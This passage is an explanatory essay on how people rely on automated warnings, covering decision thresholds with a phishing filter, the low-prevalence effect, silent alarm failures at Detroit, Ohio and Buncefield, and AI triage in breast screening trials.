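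optimal threshold = (1 − *p*)/*p* × cost of reporting a genuine message / gain from reporting a malicious one

Here *p* is the chance that the message is malicious before she looks at it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the same rule, in which the optimal threshold depends on the probability of a target and a ratio of costs and benefits. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) extends the rule to a person with an aid by replacing *p* with the chance of a target after an alarm or after no alarm. The person should then require less evidence to act after an alarm and more when there is no alarm.

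In the earlier example, 1% of the mail was malicious, and the filter had a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. If the two payoffs are equal, the clerk's optimal threshold is 99 without the filter, about 1,970 for an unflagged message and about 0.5 for a flagged one. She should therefore report a flagged message even if it looks slightly more like a genuine message than a malicious one.

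Equal payoffs are unrealistic for malicious email. Suppose instead that the benefit of reporting a malicious message is 100 times the harm of reporting a genuine one, and that the clerk's sensitivity is 2. The last two rows of the table show what she would then report.

| | No filter | Unflagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold, equal payoffs | 99 | 1,970 | 0.52 |
| Optimal threshold, unequal payoffs | 0.99 | 19.7 | 0.005 |
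| Malicious messages she reports | 84% | 31% | almost 100% |
| Genuine messages she reports | 16% | 0.6% | 95% |

Among 10,000 messages, 100 of them malicious, the clerk would miss about 16 malicious messages without the filter and report nearly 1,600 genuine ones. With the filter, she would miss three or four malicious messages and report about 110 genuine ones. But she misses 69% of the five malicious messages the filter lets through, and would have missed only 16% of them on her own. Two or three of her misses are therefore omission errors, even though her threshold is exactly right.

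If the messages that fool the filter are also harder for the clerk to recognise, she will catch fewer than 31% of them.

Real users seem to take some account of the payoffs. In *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, people who expected worse consequences were less willing to treat emails as legitimate, and people who felt more confident were more willing. Participants were cautious overall, but they were still vulnerable because they had limited ability to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones.

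### Two thresholds in one person

Robinson and Sorkin described this arrangement in 1985 as a contingent criterion, a threshold that depends on what the aid has just done. Meyer's two habits fit this model because compliance lowers the threshold for flagged items and reliance raises it for unflagged ones.

To measure a person's threshold and sensitivity, a researcher has to know which items are really targets. For unflagged items, the researcher calculates the share of targets the person reports and the share of harmless items the person reports by mistake, then uses those two shares to work out the threshold and sensitivity. Doing the same for flagged items, and for comparable items without the aid, shows how far each threshold has moved.

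The chest X-ray study by Matsumoto and colleagues has enough data for a rough version of this calculation. In the session with boxes, Radiologist 2 found far fewer of the unboxed lesions but also made far fewer mistakes on healthy X-rays. The counts give a sensitivity of about 0.8 without boxes and 0.7 with them, which is hardly a change. The threshold was almost exactly halfway between the two averages without boxes and 1.7 standard deviations above that point with them.

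The sensitivity figures are very uncertain because there were so few lesions, but the shift in threshold is far too large to be due to chance. The order of the sessions may explain part of the shift. A shift this large may also be unusual, since the number of lesions found by the other two radiologists did not drop in a similar way.

Many experiments measure reliance more simply, as the share of cases without an alert in which a person takes no action. This is easy to record, but it also includes people who would have taken no action anyway.

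### Borderline mammograms

A raised threshold matters most for borderline cases. Alberdi and colleagues describe a mammogram reader who sees a moderately suspicious feature. Without software, she would recall the woman for further tests as a precaution. With software, she waits for the prompts before deciding, and if the feature has no prompt, she doesn't recall the woman. She has found the feature and looked at it properly, so a record of her eye movements would show nothing wrong.

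Alberdi and colleagues class withdrawing a recall, which their study's rules prohibited, as "explicit" misuse because the reader herself could recognise it. A raised threshold is harder to recognise because the reader has no earlier decision, made without the software, to compare with her own.

The software's designers meant the prompts to attract attention and to have no diagnostic value. But if the software detects cancer better than chance, the absence of a prompt lowers the odds of cancer, so a reader who ignored it completely would be discarding evidence. She usually doesn't know how much it lowers the odds for the feature she is looking at.

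Readers also have a practical reason to raise the threshold. A screening programme can handle a limited number of recalls, and too many false recalls may leave it unable to cope with the real cancers. Alberdi and colleagues point out that useful prompts lead readers to recall more women, both with and without cancer. Demanding stronger evidence where there is no prompt is a reasonable way to limit total recalls, whether or not readers do it deliberately.

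Suppose, with invented figures, that prompts lead a reader to recall 15 extra women in every 1,000, one of whom has cancer. To keep her total recalls the same, she stops recalling the 15 least suspicious cases without a prompt. If those 15 include a woman with cancer half the time, the programme finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women and misses an average of 0.5 that it would have found before. Alberdi and colleagues warn that readers may raise the threshold for unprompted cases too far.

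### Miss-prone and false-alarm-prone aids

Designers can also set an aid's own threshold. A lower threshold produces more false alarms but fewer misses. The table below uses invented figures to compare one filter at two settings. In both cases, sensitivity is the same (*d′* = 3) and 1% of the mail is malicious.

| | False-alarm-prone setting | Miss-prone setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 99% | 75% |
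| False-alarm rate | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that a flagged message is malicious | 3.8% | 43% |
| Chance that an unflagged message is malicious | 1 in 7,426 | 1 in 393 |

Someone who understood these figures would rely more on the absence of a warning at the false-alarm-prone setting and comply more with warnings at the miss-prone one. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in people who have to learn how an aid tends to err by using it.

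In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) ran two experiments in which people flew a simulated drone through a series of mission legs while searching for targets and monitoring the drone's systems. They wanted to show that an aid's false alarms affect compliance and its misses affect reliance.

*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* reports an experiment in which 88 people did a flight task and also responded to a signalling system that was 90% reliable at some times and 60% at others. The system was prone to false alarms for some participants and to misses for others. The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance.

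Trust helped explain why false alarms changed compliance, but the analysis suggested that it did not explain why misses changed reliance. An employer who surveys staff on their trust in the mail filter may therefore learn something about how they treat its warnings but very little about how they treat unflagged mail.

Other experiments have found that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. The odds rule gives little reason for this, because the false-alarm rate hardly changes how strongly silence indicates that nothing is wrong. People may notice false alarms more than misses because false alarms interrupt their work, while a miss can pass undetected.

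Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested this possibility by making the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Sixty-eight people monitored drones using a collision-avoidance aid prone to either misses or false alarms. Both types of aid reduced trust by a similar amount, but people complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one. Differences in how noticeable the errors were, or in overall trust, therefore can't easily explain the pattern.

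These changes are in the right direction under the odds rule, so relying more on an aid that is prone to false alarms is not in itself a sign of bias. To identify a bias, a researcher would have to compare the size of the change with the optimal size.

The two types of aid may not differ on every measure of performance. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (2018), people searched simulated baggage alone or with an aid of either type, under a points system that encouraged them to be cautious, lenient or neutral about reporting targets. They reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid under every points system. But there was no evidence from their speed or accuracy that one type of error was generally more harmful.

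High reliance also does less damage when the aid misses little. In the mail example, a clerk who accepted every unflagged message would let through one malicious message in 10,000 at the false-alarm-prone setting. At the miss-prone setting, the filter misses 25, so a clerk suspicious enough to catch 15 of them would still let through ten. However, the false-alarm-prone setting produces 2,475 false alarms, which take time and could lead her to ignore the 99 correct warnings mixed in with them.

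### When targets are rare

A person's threshold for acting can also rise without them thinking about the aid. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them, which researchers call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that first examined it. When they reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Later experiments found the effect in searches for letters, driving hazards and skin lesions.

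Laboratory studies most often compare performance when half of all searches contain a target with performance when only a few do, but targets are even rarer at work. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the rate well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports about 115 breast cancers per 100,000 cases in Australia and notes that airport security officers also show the low-prevalence effect. In the mail example, the rate is lower still, as only about 0.05% of unflagged messages are malicious.

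The formula also implies that a good decision-maker would demand more evidence when targets are rarer. If the payoffs are equal, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 1% raises the optimal threshold from 1 to 99. The payoffs in cancer screening are very unequal, so the same shift could be far too large there.

A clerk could also count the same information twice. If she already demands more evidence because bad messages are so rare among unflagged mail, she should not demand still more because the filter has raised no warning. The low rate among unflagged mail already accounts for the lack of a warning. But telling people the rate may not have the same effect as letting them experience it. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations about prevalence affect visual search differently depending on whether they come from experience or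 from instructions.

### A higher threshold or lower sensitivity

The same review of earlier work gives two possible reasons for the low-prevalence effect. People may want stronger evidence before they call something a target, or they may stop searching too soon when they haven't found one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds a third possibility, that people get so used to responding "no target" that they do it too quickly.

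False alarms help to distinguish a higher threshold from lower sensitivity. A higher threshold should reduce both hits and false alarms. If hits fall but false alarms don't, sensitivity has fallen.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports results that fit a higher threshold very well. As prevalence fell from 50% to 10%, people's hit rate fell from 58% to 40%, and the share of searches without a target in which they wrongly reported one fell from 2% to 0.4%. Sensitivity calculated from these averages barely changed, from about 2.3 at the higher prevalence to 2.4 at the lower.

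Stopping early would also reduce false alarms, because people would look at fewer items they could mistake for a target, but probably not by this much. If people had simply examined a third fewer items, hits and false alarms would both have fallen by about a third. Hits fell by about that much, but false alarms fell by four-fifths. People may still have done some early stopping as well as using a higher threshold.

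The results in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* look more like a loss of sensitivity. In four continuous search experiments, people responded more slowly to rare targets and missed more of them, but the target rate did not affect false alarms. A higher threshold alone would not produce this pattern.

However, people averaged only 1.3 to 6.4 false alarms per session, which left little room for a decrease. According to the paper, this may have caused a mild floor effect, but one that is unlikely to have hidden a change completely. Some false alarms may also have been slips of the finger, which would be equally common whatever people's thresholds were.

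The reduced search described in the previous section can also lower measured sensitivity, even if people judge what they see as well as before, because someone who never looks at a target has no evidence about it. Researchers need a record of where people looked to distinguish reduced search from worse judgment.

### Rare attacks in email and network traffic

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested the low-prevalence effect with a simulation of clerical work. Each participant handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 attacks).

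Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the mail. Accuracy followed a logarithmic curve across the three rates, falling by roughly the same amount each time attacks became half as common. Sawyer and Hancock concluded that automated defences create a "prevalence paradox", in which filters that stop more attacks leave people more likely to fall for the rest.

There is little evidence for a precise curve. Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), an article by a company that sells mail security and staff training, reports a sample of 33 students and warns against accepting the conclusion blindly. If the groups were equal in size, the 1% result comes from 11 students and 33 attacks in total. A logarithmic curve would also eventually predict accuracy below zero, so it is a poor guide to an inbox where one message in 2,000 is malicious.

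Sawyer and Hancock varied how common attacks were, so their result would apply to anyone who rarely sees one, with or without a filter. Kaspersky says they also suggested a second mechanism, in which protective technology makes people trust the system and relax. Testing that would require comparing people who see the same few attacks but differ in whether they believe a filter is protecting them.

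In a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the finding with real emails, and more of them. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the group. Sensitivity, threshold and miss rate did not differ significantly between the groups. This doesn't rule out an effect, because at 1% each person again sees very few phishing emails, which makes individual miss rates very noisy. Wei also did not account for how fluent participants were in English.

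Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, found that low phishing prevalence and a high email load could both influence how people classified emails. But their participants detected phishing at close to chance levels, even though they were overconfident and found the task easy. When people can barely distinguish phishing from legitimate email, a higher threshold for acting mostly replaces false alarms with missed phishing emails.

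How much rarity matters may depend on workload. In *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016), 24 volunteers watched lists of internet addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes. They had to press a key within three seconds when a new entry matched one already on the list. The display updated eight or 16 times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of updates contained a match.

| Matches detected | 8 updates a minute | 16 updates a minute |
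|---|---|---|
| 5% of updates contain a match | 88.5% | 55.7% |
| 20% of updates contain a match | 89.1% | 77.2% |

Rarity made almost no difference to detection rates at the slower pace but lowered them by more than 20 percentage points at the faster one. The group with the lowest detection rate saw twice as many matches as the slow group with the same percentage of matches (32 against 16), so long waits between matches can't explain the drop. Each group had only six people, though, and the interaction between pace and rarity narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Detection rates alone also don't show whether the volunteers wanted stronger evidence or failed to see the matches in time.

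The review *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* cites research outside the laboratory by Redmiles and colleagues, in which users were 59% less likely to click on spam in countries where spam was more common. The direction of this difference is consistent with the low-prevalence effect. But countries differ in many other ways, and people who see a lot of spam may also have become better at recognising it.

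The prevalence paradox concerns the chance that each attack succeeds, not the total number of successful attacks, although the review describes it as a dilemma for defenders. When targets became 50 times rarer in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose about fourfold, so missed targets fell from about 35 to three per 1,000 searches. A filter could increase the number of successful attacks through rarity alone only if people's miss rate rose by a larger factor than the filter reduced the attacks. In the mail example, the miss rate would have to rise more than 20-fold, which is impossible if the clerk already misses more than 5% of malicious messages without the filter.

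Sawyer and Hancock also consider whether attackers could exploit the effect by keeping attacks rare, so that the person fails instead of the software. By the same arithmetic, sending fewer emails would gain nothing for an attacker who only wanted as many victims as possible. It would benefit someone who needed just one fraudulent payment to go through, and who could prepare only a few convincing messages anyway, if the target received almost no other malicious email.

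## When the warning system has failed and its silence means nothing

An aid that gives no alert may have examined the item and found nothing, may never have examined it, or may have stopped working. The user usually sees the same thing in all three cases. An unmarked email may have passed the filter, carried a password-protected attachment that the filter couldn't open, or arrived while the filter was down.

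In the earlier mail example, about 1 in 1,970 unflagged messages was malicious when the filter was working. If the filter is down 1% of the time and nobody knows when, the figure rises to about 1 in 1,660. If it is down 10% of the time, the figure is about 1 in 680.

Results are worse than these averages during an outage, when one message in 100 is malicious but the clerk still reads each message as if the filter had passed it. With the unequal payoffs and the sensitivity used earlier, she would miss 69% of the malicious messages that arrived during the outage. If she knew the filter was down, she would lower her response threshold and miss only 16%.

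A long silence can reveal a failure. The filter in the example flags about 145 of every 10,000 messages, so if it is working, the chance that it flags none of 500 messages is less than 1 in 1,000. If the clerk starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the filter has failed, then after ten days at 50 messages a day without a warning, she should be more than 90% sure that it has. This doesn't help with an alarm that hardly ever sounds. A warning that goes off only when pilots start a takeoff with the wings wrongly set is silent on nearly every flight, whether it works or not.

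### Northwest Airlines flight 255

On 16 August 1987, a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. These movable surfaces on the back and front edges of the wings provide extra lift at low speed. The aircraft hit a light pole half a mile beyond the runway and crashed, killing 156 people.

According to the *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the first officer would normally have extended the flaps soon after the aircraft began to taxi. At about that time, he had to copy new airport information and then look up whether the aircraft was light enough for a shorter runway. Neither pilot called for the taxi checklist, which began with the flaps and slats. The NTSB could not establish why the first officer left the flaps up. It thought the habit of extending them was so strong that both pilots may have assumed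 he had done it.

Engine power began to rise about 37 seconds before the first officer called "Rotate", the cue to raise the nose. During that time, a horn and an electronic voice should have warned the pilots about the flaps and slats, but the cockpit recording contains neither. The NTSB traced the warning's power loss to a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1988), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives three possible reasons. Someone may have opened the breaker deliberately, it may have tripped without the pilots noticing, or it may have stopped conducting while it still looked closed. The evidence did not show which of these had happened.

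The manufacturer later asked the NTSB to reopen the investigation, saying the pilots might have disconnected a similar alarm on another aircraft two days earlier, according to a brief item in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). If they had also disconnected this one, they would have known that its silence meant nothing. But the manufacturer had an interest in that explanation, and the NTSB had found no evidence that anyone touched the breaker at Detroit.

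The pilots had other signs of the problem. The flap indicators showed "up", and two lights that should have been on for takeoff were dark. All of these were at or beyond the edge of the area pilots normally watch during takeoff. The automatic throttle also failed to engage at first, because the pilots had skipped another item on the same checklist. They fixed that within seconds and continued the takeoff.

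The silence probably did not cause the original mistake. The pilots skipped the checklist while taxiing, when a working takeoff warning would also have been silent. A crew with no such warning would presumably also have left the flaps up and had the same small chance of noticing during the takeoff run. This looks more like the loss of a safeguard than an omission error in the strict sense.

Reliance could still have played a part over a longer period, because pilots who know that a horn will catch a forgotten flap setting may become more casual about checklists. The NTSB thought both men were used to running checklists as loosely as they did that evening. Gradual dependence on the horn would explain that habit, but ordinary slack standards would explain it just as well.

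### The 2003 North American blackout

The evidence that people relied on the warning system is much better for the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off power to 50 million people in eight American states and Canada, according to The Register (2004). The blackout began in Ohio, where operators in the utility FirstEnergy's control room ran its part of the grid. They depended on a program that sounded an alarm when equipment failed or a reading went out of range. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* gives the sequence of events.

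| Time | On the grid | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | No alarm |
| 14:32 | | A neighbouring utility, AEP, calls about the trip, but FirstEnergy has no record of it |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails | No alarm |
| 15:19 | | AEP calls to confirm the 14:27 trip, and an operator replies that there have been no alarms and he sees no problem |
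| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails | No alarm |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line fails for good | No alarm |
| 15:42 | | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line fails, and the blackout starts to spread | |

The first three lines to fail had touched overgrown trees. The alarm program had stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. However, the rest of the system generally kept collecting accurate readings and sending them to neighbouring control rooms. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the failed lines on their own screens, but only by searching many displays. They had no wall map of the grid that might have shown the outages at a glance.

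The operators also received a series of phone calls, many of them from people who were right. Besides AEP, a nuclear plant reported voltage spikes, and the organisation coordinating the regional grid called about an overload. By about 15:35 the operators suspected that something was wrong, but one of them thought it must be "somebody else's problem" because his own system wasn't showing anything.

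The 15:19 call is unusually direct evidence of reliance on alarms. The operator had correct information from a neighbour, but he gave the absence of alarms as his reason for seeing no problem. However, another operator's log has an entry marked 14:14 that mentions the loss of alarms. If he wrote it at the time, one person in the room knew they had failed, but the Task Force could not tell whether he added it later.

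A control room that had never had alarms would have organised its work quite differently, so a better comparison for these operators is with operators who knew that their alarms were off. The Task Force says that such operators could potentially have kept watch by scanning the displays continuously. They would also have had no reason to treat the lack of an alarm as grounds for dismissing AEP's call.

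Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. The Task Force found through modelling that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed would have been enough. But the operators, who had no simulator training for emergencies, had about 20 minutes after they recognised a possible emergency and neither cut demand nor formally declared an emergency. With working alarms, they would have had about an hour from the first permanent line failure, but they might not have acted in that time either.

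The regional coordinator, MISO, used a computer model of the grid to look for dangerous overloads. The model normally updated every five minutes. An analyst switched off the automatic updates to fix an error, got a good result by hand, then forgot to switch the updates back on and went to lunch. The software was still in working order, but it did not check the grid for overloads for more than an hour.

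Investigators disagreed about how much blame to put on the alarm program. According to The Register, the Task Force's final report lists the alarms' "silent failure" as one of the direct causes. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the industry body responsible for grid reliability, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and instead looks for causes in the decisions of people and organisations. NERC's approach is more useful for prevention because programs will sometimes stall, but FirstEnergy could have arranged for its operators to find out when the alarm program did.

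### The Buncefield fuel depot

The Buncefield depot, north of London, stored fuel that arrived by pipeline. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing into Tank 912. A gauge displayed the fuel level in the control room and triggered alarms at three heights. A separate switch, set higher still, was supposed to sound a final alarm and shut off the flow.

According to *Buncefield*, a report on the accident's underlying causes by British safety regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority), the tank's gauge stuck at 03:05. Its reading was below all three alarm levels, so none of those alarms could sound however full the tank became. The switch also failed. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 05:37, and the vapour exploded soon after 06:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

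The supervisors routinely relied on the alarms, letting a tank fill until one sounded. Anyone could call up the frozen reading for Tank 912, but the screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and that tank's window was behind about four others. The supervisors also had no direct display of the flow rate for this pipeline, and did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

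It is harder to say what the Buncefield supervisors would have done without alarms than what the Ohio operators would have done. FirstEnergy's data were still correct, so an operator who looked would have seen the actual conditions. A Buncefield supervisor who looked once at Tank 912 would have seen a believable level with room to spare. To detect the fault, he would have had to look again later and notice that the number hadn't changed. A supervisor with no alarms might have done that routinely, or might have calculated when the tank would be full, but the investigators couldn't test this.

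The supervisors knew the gauge was unreliable, since it had stuck 14 times in just over three months. One had asked for a second high-level switch as a backup. They had also brought in a small alarm clock, which would ring even if the gauge stuck, and sometimes used it to remind them that a tank was nearly full. But their general distrust of the gauge did not lead anyone to check this tank that night.

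Having two safeguards may have made matters worse. The Competent Authority says that the gauge's failings increased reliance on the switch, but the switch was often inoperable, which increased reliance on the gauge.

### What accident reports leave out

Investigators start from a disaster, so they rarely count the times an alarm failed and somebody noticed in time. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before 2003 without a blackout on the scale of that year's. Supervisors at Buncefield evidently noticed the gauge sticking many times, because they reset it or called in the contractor. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from these incidents, because episodes that went unnoticed and did no harm may have left no record.

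An accident report can show that an alarm was silent and what else people could have seen. Recordings sometimes also show what people said before they knew the outcome. This makes the FirstEnergy phone calls better evidence than later recollections.

The reports have no comparison group, so they can't show how many other operators would have made the same mistake, or how many would have made it without the alarm system. They also make the other signs look more obvious than they were. The calls to FirstEnergy came in on a hot afternoon with heavy demand, when the staff regarded low voltages as normal.

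### Signals that a monitor is working

Designers can reduce the ambiguity with a status signal that shows whether a monitor is running or what it has examined. The Task Force notes that an alarm system can be set up to raise an alarm about its own failure, but FirstEnergy's was not. When its servers failed, they automatically paged the computer staff, who began repairs but did not tell the operators, who were relying on the absence of alarms.

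The DC-9 had a cockpit light to indicate failures of the warning unit, but it stayed dark. The unit's self-monitoring covered about 80% of its internal parts and did not treat a loss of incoming power as a fault. The manufacturer had designed the light to show maintenance crews when to replace the unit, and a new unit would not have fixed a fault in the aircraft's wiring. Pilots could easily have taken the dark light to mean that all was well, so it was ambiguous in the same way as the silent horn.

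The manufacturer's safety analysis wrongly stated that the light would come on if the power failed, and the FAA approved it. An FAA engineer testified that the agency would have approved it even with the correct information, because the warning was "a non-essential system" and pilots had other ways to check their flaps. But the warning matters most when pilots have skipped those other checks. The NTSB recommended changing the light so that it also comes on when the unit loses power.

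A light that stays on while everything works is safer in one respect, because a monitor with no power can't keep it lit. But someone has to notice when it goes out. The Detroit pilots missed two dark lights. In FirstEnergy's control room, the pens on the paper charts drew flat lines while the servers were down, and there is no sign that any operator noticed. A better design adds a second device that sounds an alarm when the monitor stops sending a regular signal.

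That second device also has to check that alarms work, not only that the alarm program is running. At 15:08, FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main server, and its diagnostics confirmed that every expected process was running. These included the alarm program, which was still frozen. A test that created an artificial fault and checked that an alarm reached the operators' screens would have exposed the problem.

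Airlines adopted a test of this kind after the Detroit crash. According to AOPA's *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents*, Northwest had required crews to test the takeoff warning when they first received an aircraft, and the FAA later required a test before every takeoff. The NTSB supported the change but pointed out that a test does not reveal a later failure. At Detroit, the breaker might have opened during taxiing.

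A test can even disable the monitor. The high-level switch at Buncefield had a lever for routine testing, and after each test a padlock was supposed to hold the lever in its working position. The installers thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off. After tests, staff left the lever in a position that disabled the switch, or free to fall into that position. They then had a reason to trust the switch because it had been tested, although the test had left it useless.

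Another approach is to check whether readings make sense. The Competent Authority says that later versions of the Buncefield gauge system could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests that the installed version already had a similar feature, which let operators enter the movement they expected in a tank and could raise an alarm if the level did not follow it. Operators had apparently not set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night. Because someone has to set up this check for each delivery, it can fail without anyone noticing, just as the alarm can.

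For a mail filter, the status of individual messages also matters. The filter could mark every message it was unable to scan, but if the marking failed, people could not tell whether an unmarked message had been scanned. It could also mark scanned messages, so that a missing mark would mean the message had not been scanned, but some people would take a "scanned" mark as a guarantee that the whole message was safe.

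If a process can be delayed, the safest response to a failed monitor may be to stop it. A mail server can hold messages until the filter is running again, and an aircraft can stay at the gate. A power grid can't be stopped, so its operators need to know how to manage without alarms. When a safeguard interrupts people too often, they look for ways around it. One of the NTSB's possible explanations for the dead circuit breaker was that someone had pulled it to silence a nuisance warning.

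## When only flagged items are sent to a reviewer

People can check an unflagged item only if it reaches them. Many organisations use an aid to select which items a person sees, or to set how many people see each one. A target that the aid misses then gets little or no review, however careful the staff are.

If an unflagged item contains a target, the result is the same as if a reviewer had neglected the item. But strictly speaking, nobody made an omission error, because nobody had the chance to notice the target. Whoever wrote the routing rule decided in advance that unflagged items needed less attention. That may be a good decision when targets are rare and reviewers are scarce, but if it is a bad one, reviewers can't correct it by being more conscientious.

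### One reading instead of two

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, which found more cancers with AI support than without it, used the AI to decide which mammograms still needed two readers.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used software that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. Examinations with a score of 10 went to two radiologists, and all the others went to one. The software marked suspicious areas only on examinations that scored 8 or more, so about 70% had no marks. Radiologists could see the score in their worklist and on the screen while they read.

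A low score could therefore lead to a missed cancer because it removed the second reader and because the remaining reader knew that the software had found little to worry about.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the procedure reduced readings by 44%, with 61,248 in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group. Radiologists still found more cancers in the AI group, 338 against 262.

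*Interval cancers*, which come to light between screenings, were no more common with AI support. NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer* reports 82 among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the control group. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper limit is below 20%, so the result met the researchers' criterion, but a modest increase is still possible.

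These totals could still hide a drop in detection among women with low scores, since radiologists were told to recall nearly all women in the top 1% of risk. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about 23 in a group the size of the AI group. Some of those 23 would have scored 10 and had a second reading anyway. In earlier studies of the same software, 10–13% of the cancers found at screening scored below 10, as did 55% of interval cancers. If the share is between those figures for cancers that only a second reader finds, dropping the second reading would have left roughly two to 13 cancers undetected. Overall, radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group.

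A trial could measure this loss directly by randomly assigning low-scoring examinations to one reader or two. It would have to be very large because so few cancers are involved.

MASAI also had a sensible rule for missing scores. The software failed to process 342 examinations in the AI group, and these went to standard double reading. This avoided the mistake people made in Ohio and at Buncefield, where they treated the lack of an alert from a failed alarm as a sign of low risk.

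The result can't be generalized to every way of using AI in screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pooled MASAI with two other prospective studies but advised readers not to use the pooled figure, because the three studies addressed different questions. One of the other studies replaced one of the two radiologists with AI for every woman, and the other used AI to assist a single radiologist.

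### "Normal" tags in German screening

In PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme, both readers still read each examination, but they could see which ones the software had tagged "normal". *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. For each examination, radiologists chose whether to use a viewer with AI support. The software tagged 56.7% of all examinations this way, and the viewer had a separate list where radiologists could read them quickly, one after another.

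Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert. This difference is weak evidence that the tags made them search less, because harmless-looking mammograms probably take less time to read and the study could not measure reading times without the AI viewer. But Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags may reduce recalls of healthy women through automation bias. The same bias would also make radiologists less likely to recall a woman whose cancer the software had missed.

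The software scored every examination, including those that both radiologists read without the AI viewer. This makes it possible to compare how radiologists handled tagged examinations in the two groups.

| Examinations the software considered normal | At least one reader used the AI viewer | Neither reader used it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
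| Woman recalled for more tests | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

At the rate in the right-hand column, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. Omission errors are not the most likely explanation for this gap, although they would produce one like it. Radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women with tagged examinations, which would be unlikely if they were passing those examinations without checking them carefully. Chance could also account for much of the gap, because there were only 45 cancers.

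The groups may also have differed to begin with. The AI viewer lacked some tools for examining suspicious images, and some radiologists used it mainly for tagged examinations and switched to their usual software for the rest. A radiologist who noticed something odd on a tagged examination might also have switched, moving a likely cancer into the other group. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted their main results for the radiologists' choices, but the counts in the table are unadjusted.

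Even if omission errors did account for all 16 missing cancers, the software's alerts led to far more cancer diagnoses, 204 in total. The viewer showed an alert when a radiologist judged an examination harmless but the software rated it highly suspicious.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read, and the detection rate would have been 16.7% above the control group's, compared with 17.6% when they read everything. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers in the table. Radiologists had recalled 1,905 women to find those 20, or about 95 for each cancer. In the AI group as a whole, they recalled about seven for each cancer.

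The 20 cancers are only those that radiologists found, so leaving the tagged examinations unread may be a less reasonable trade than it looks on these figures. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme detected only about 70–72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading. Some women with tagged examinations will have had cancers that neither the software nor the radiologists noticed, and Eisemann and colleagues will need two to three years of follow-up to count them.

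### When every case still reaches a person

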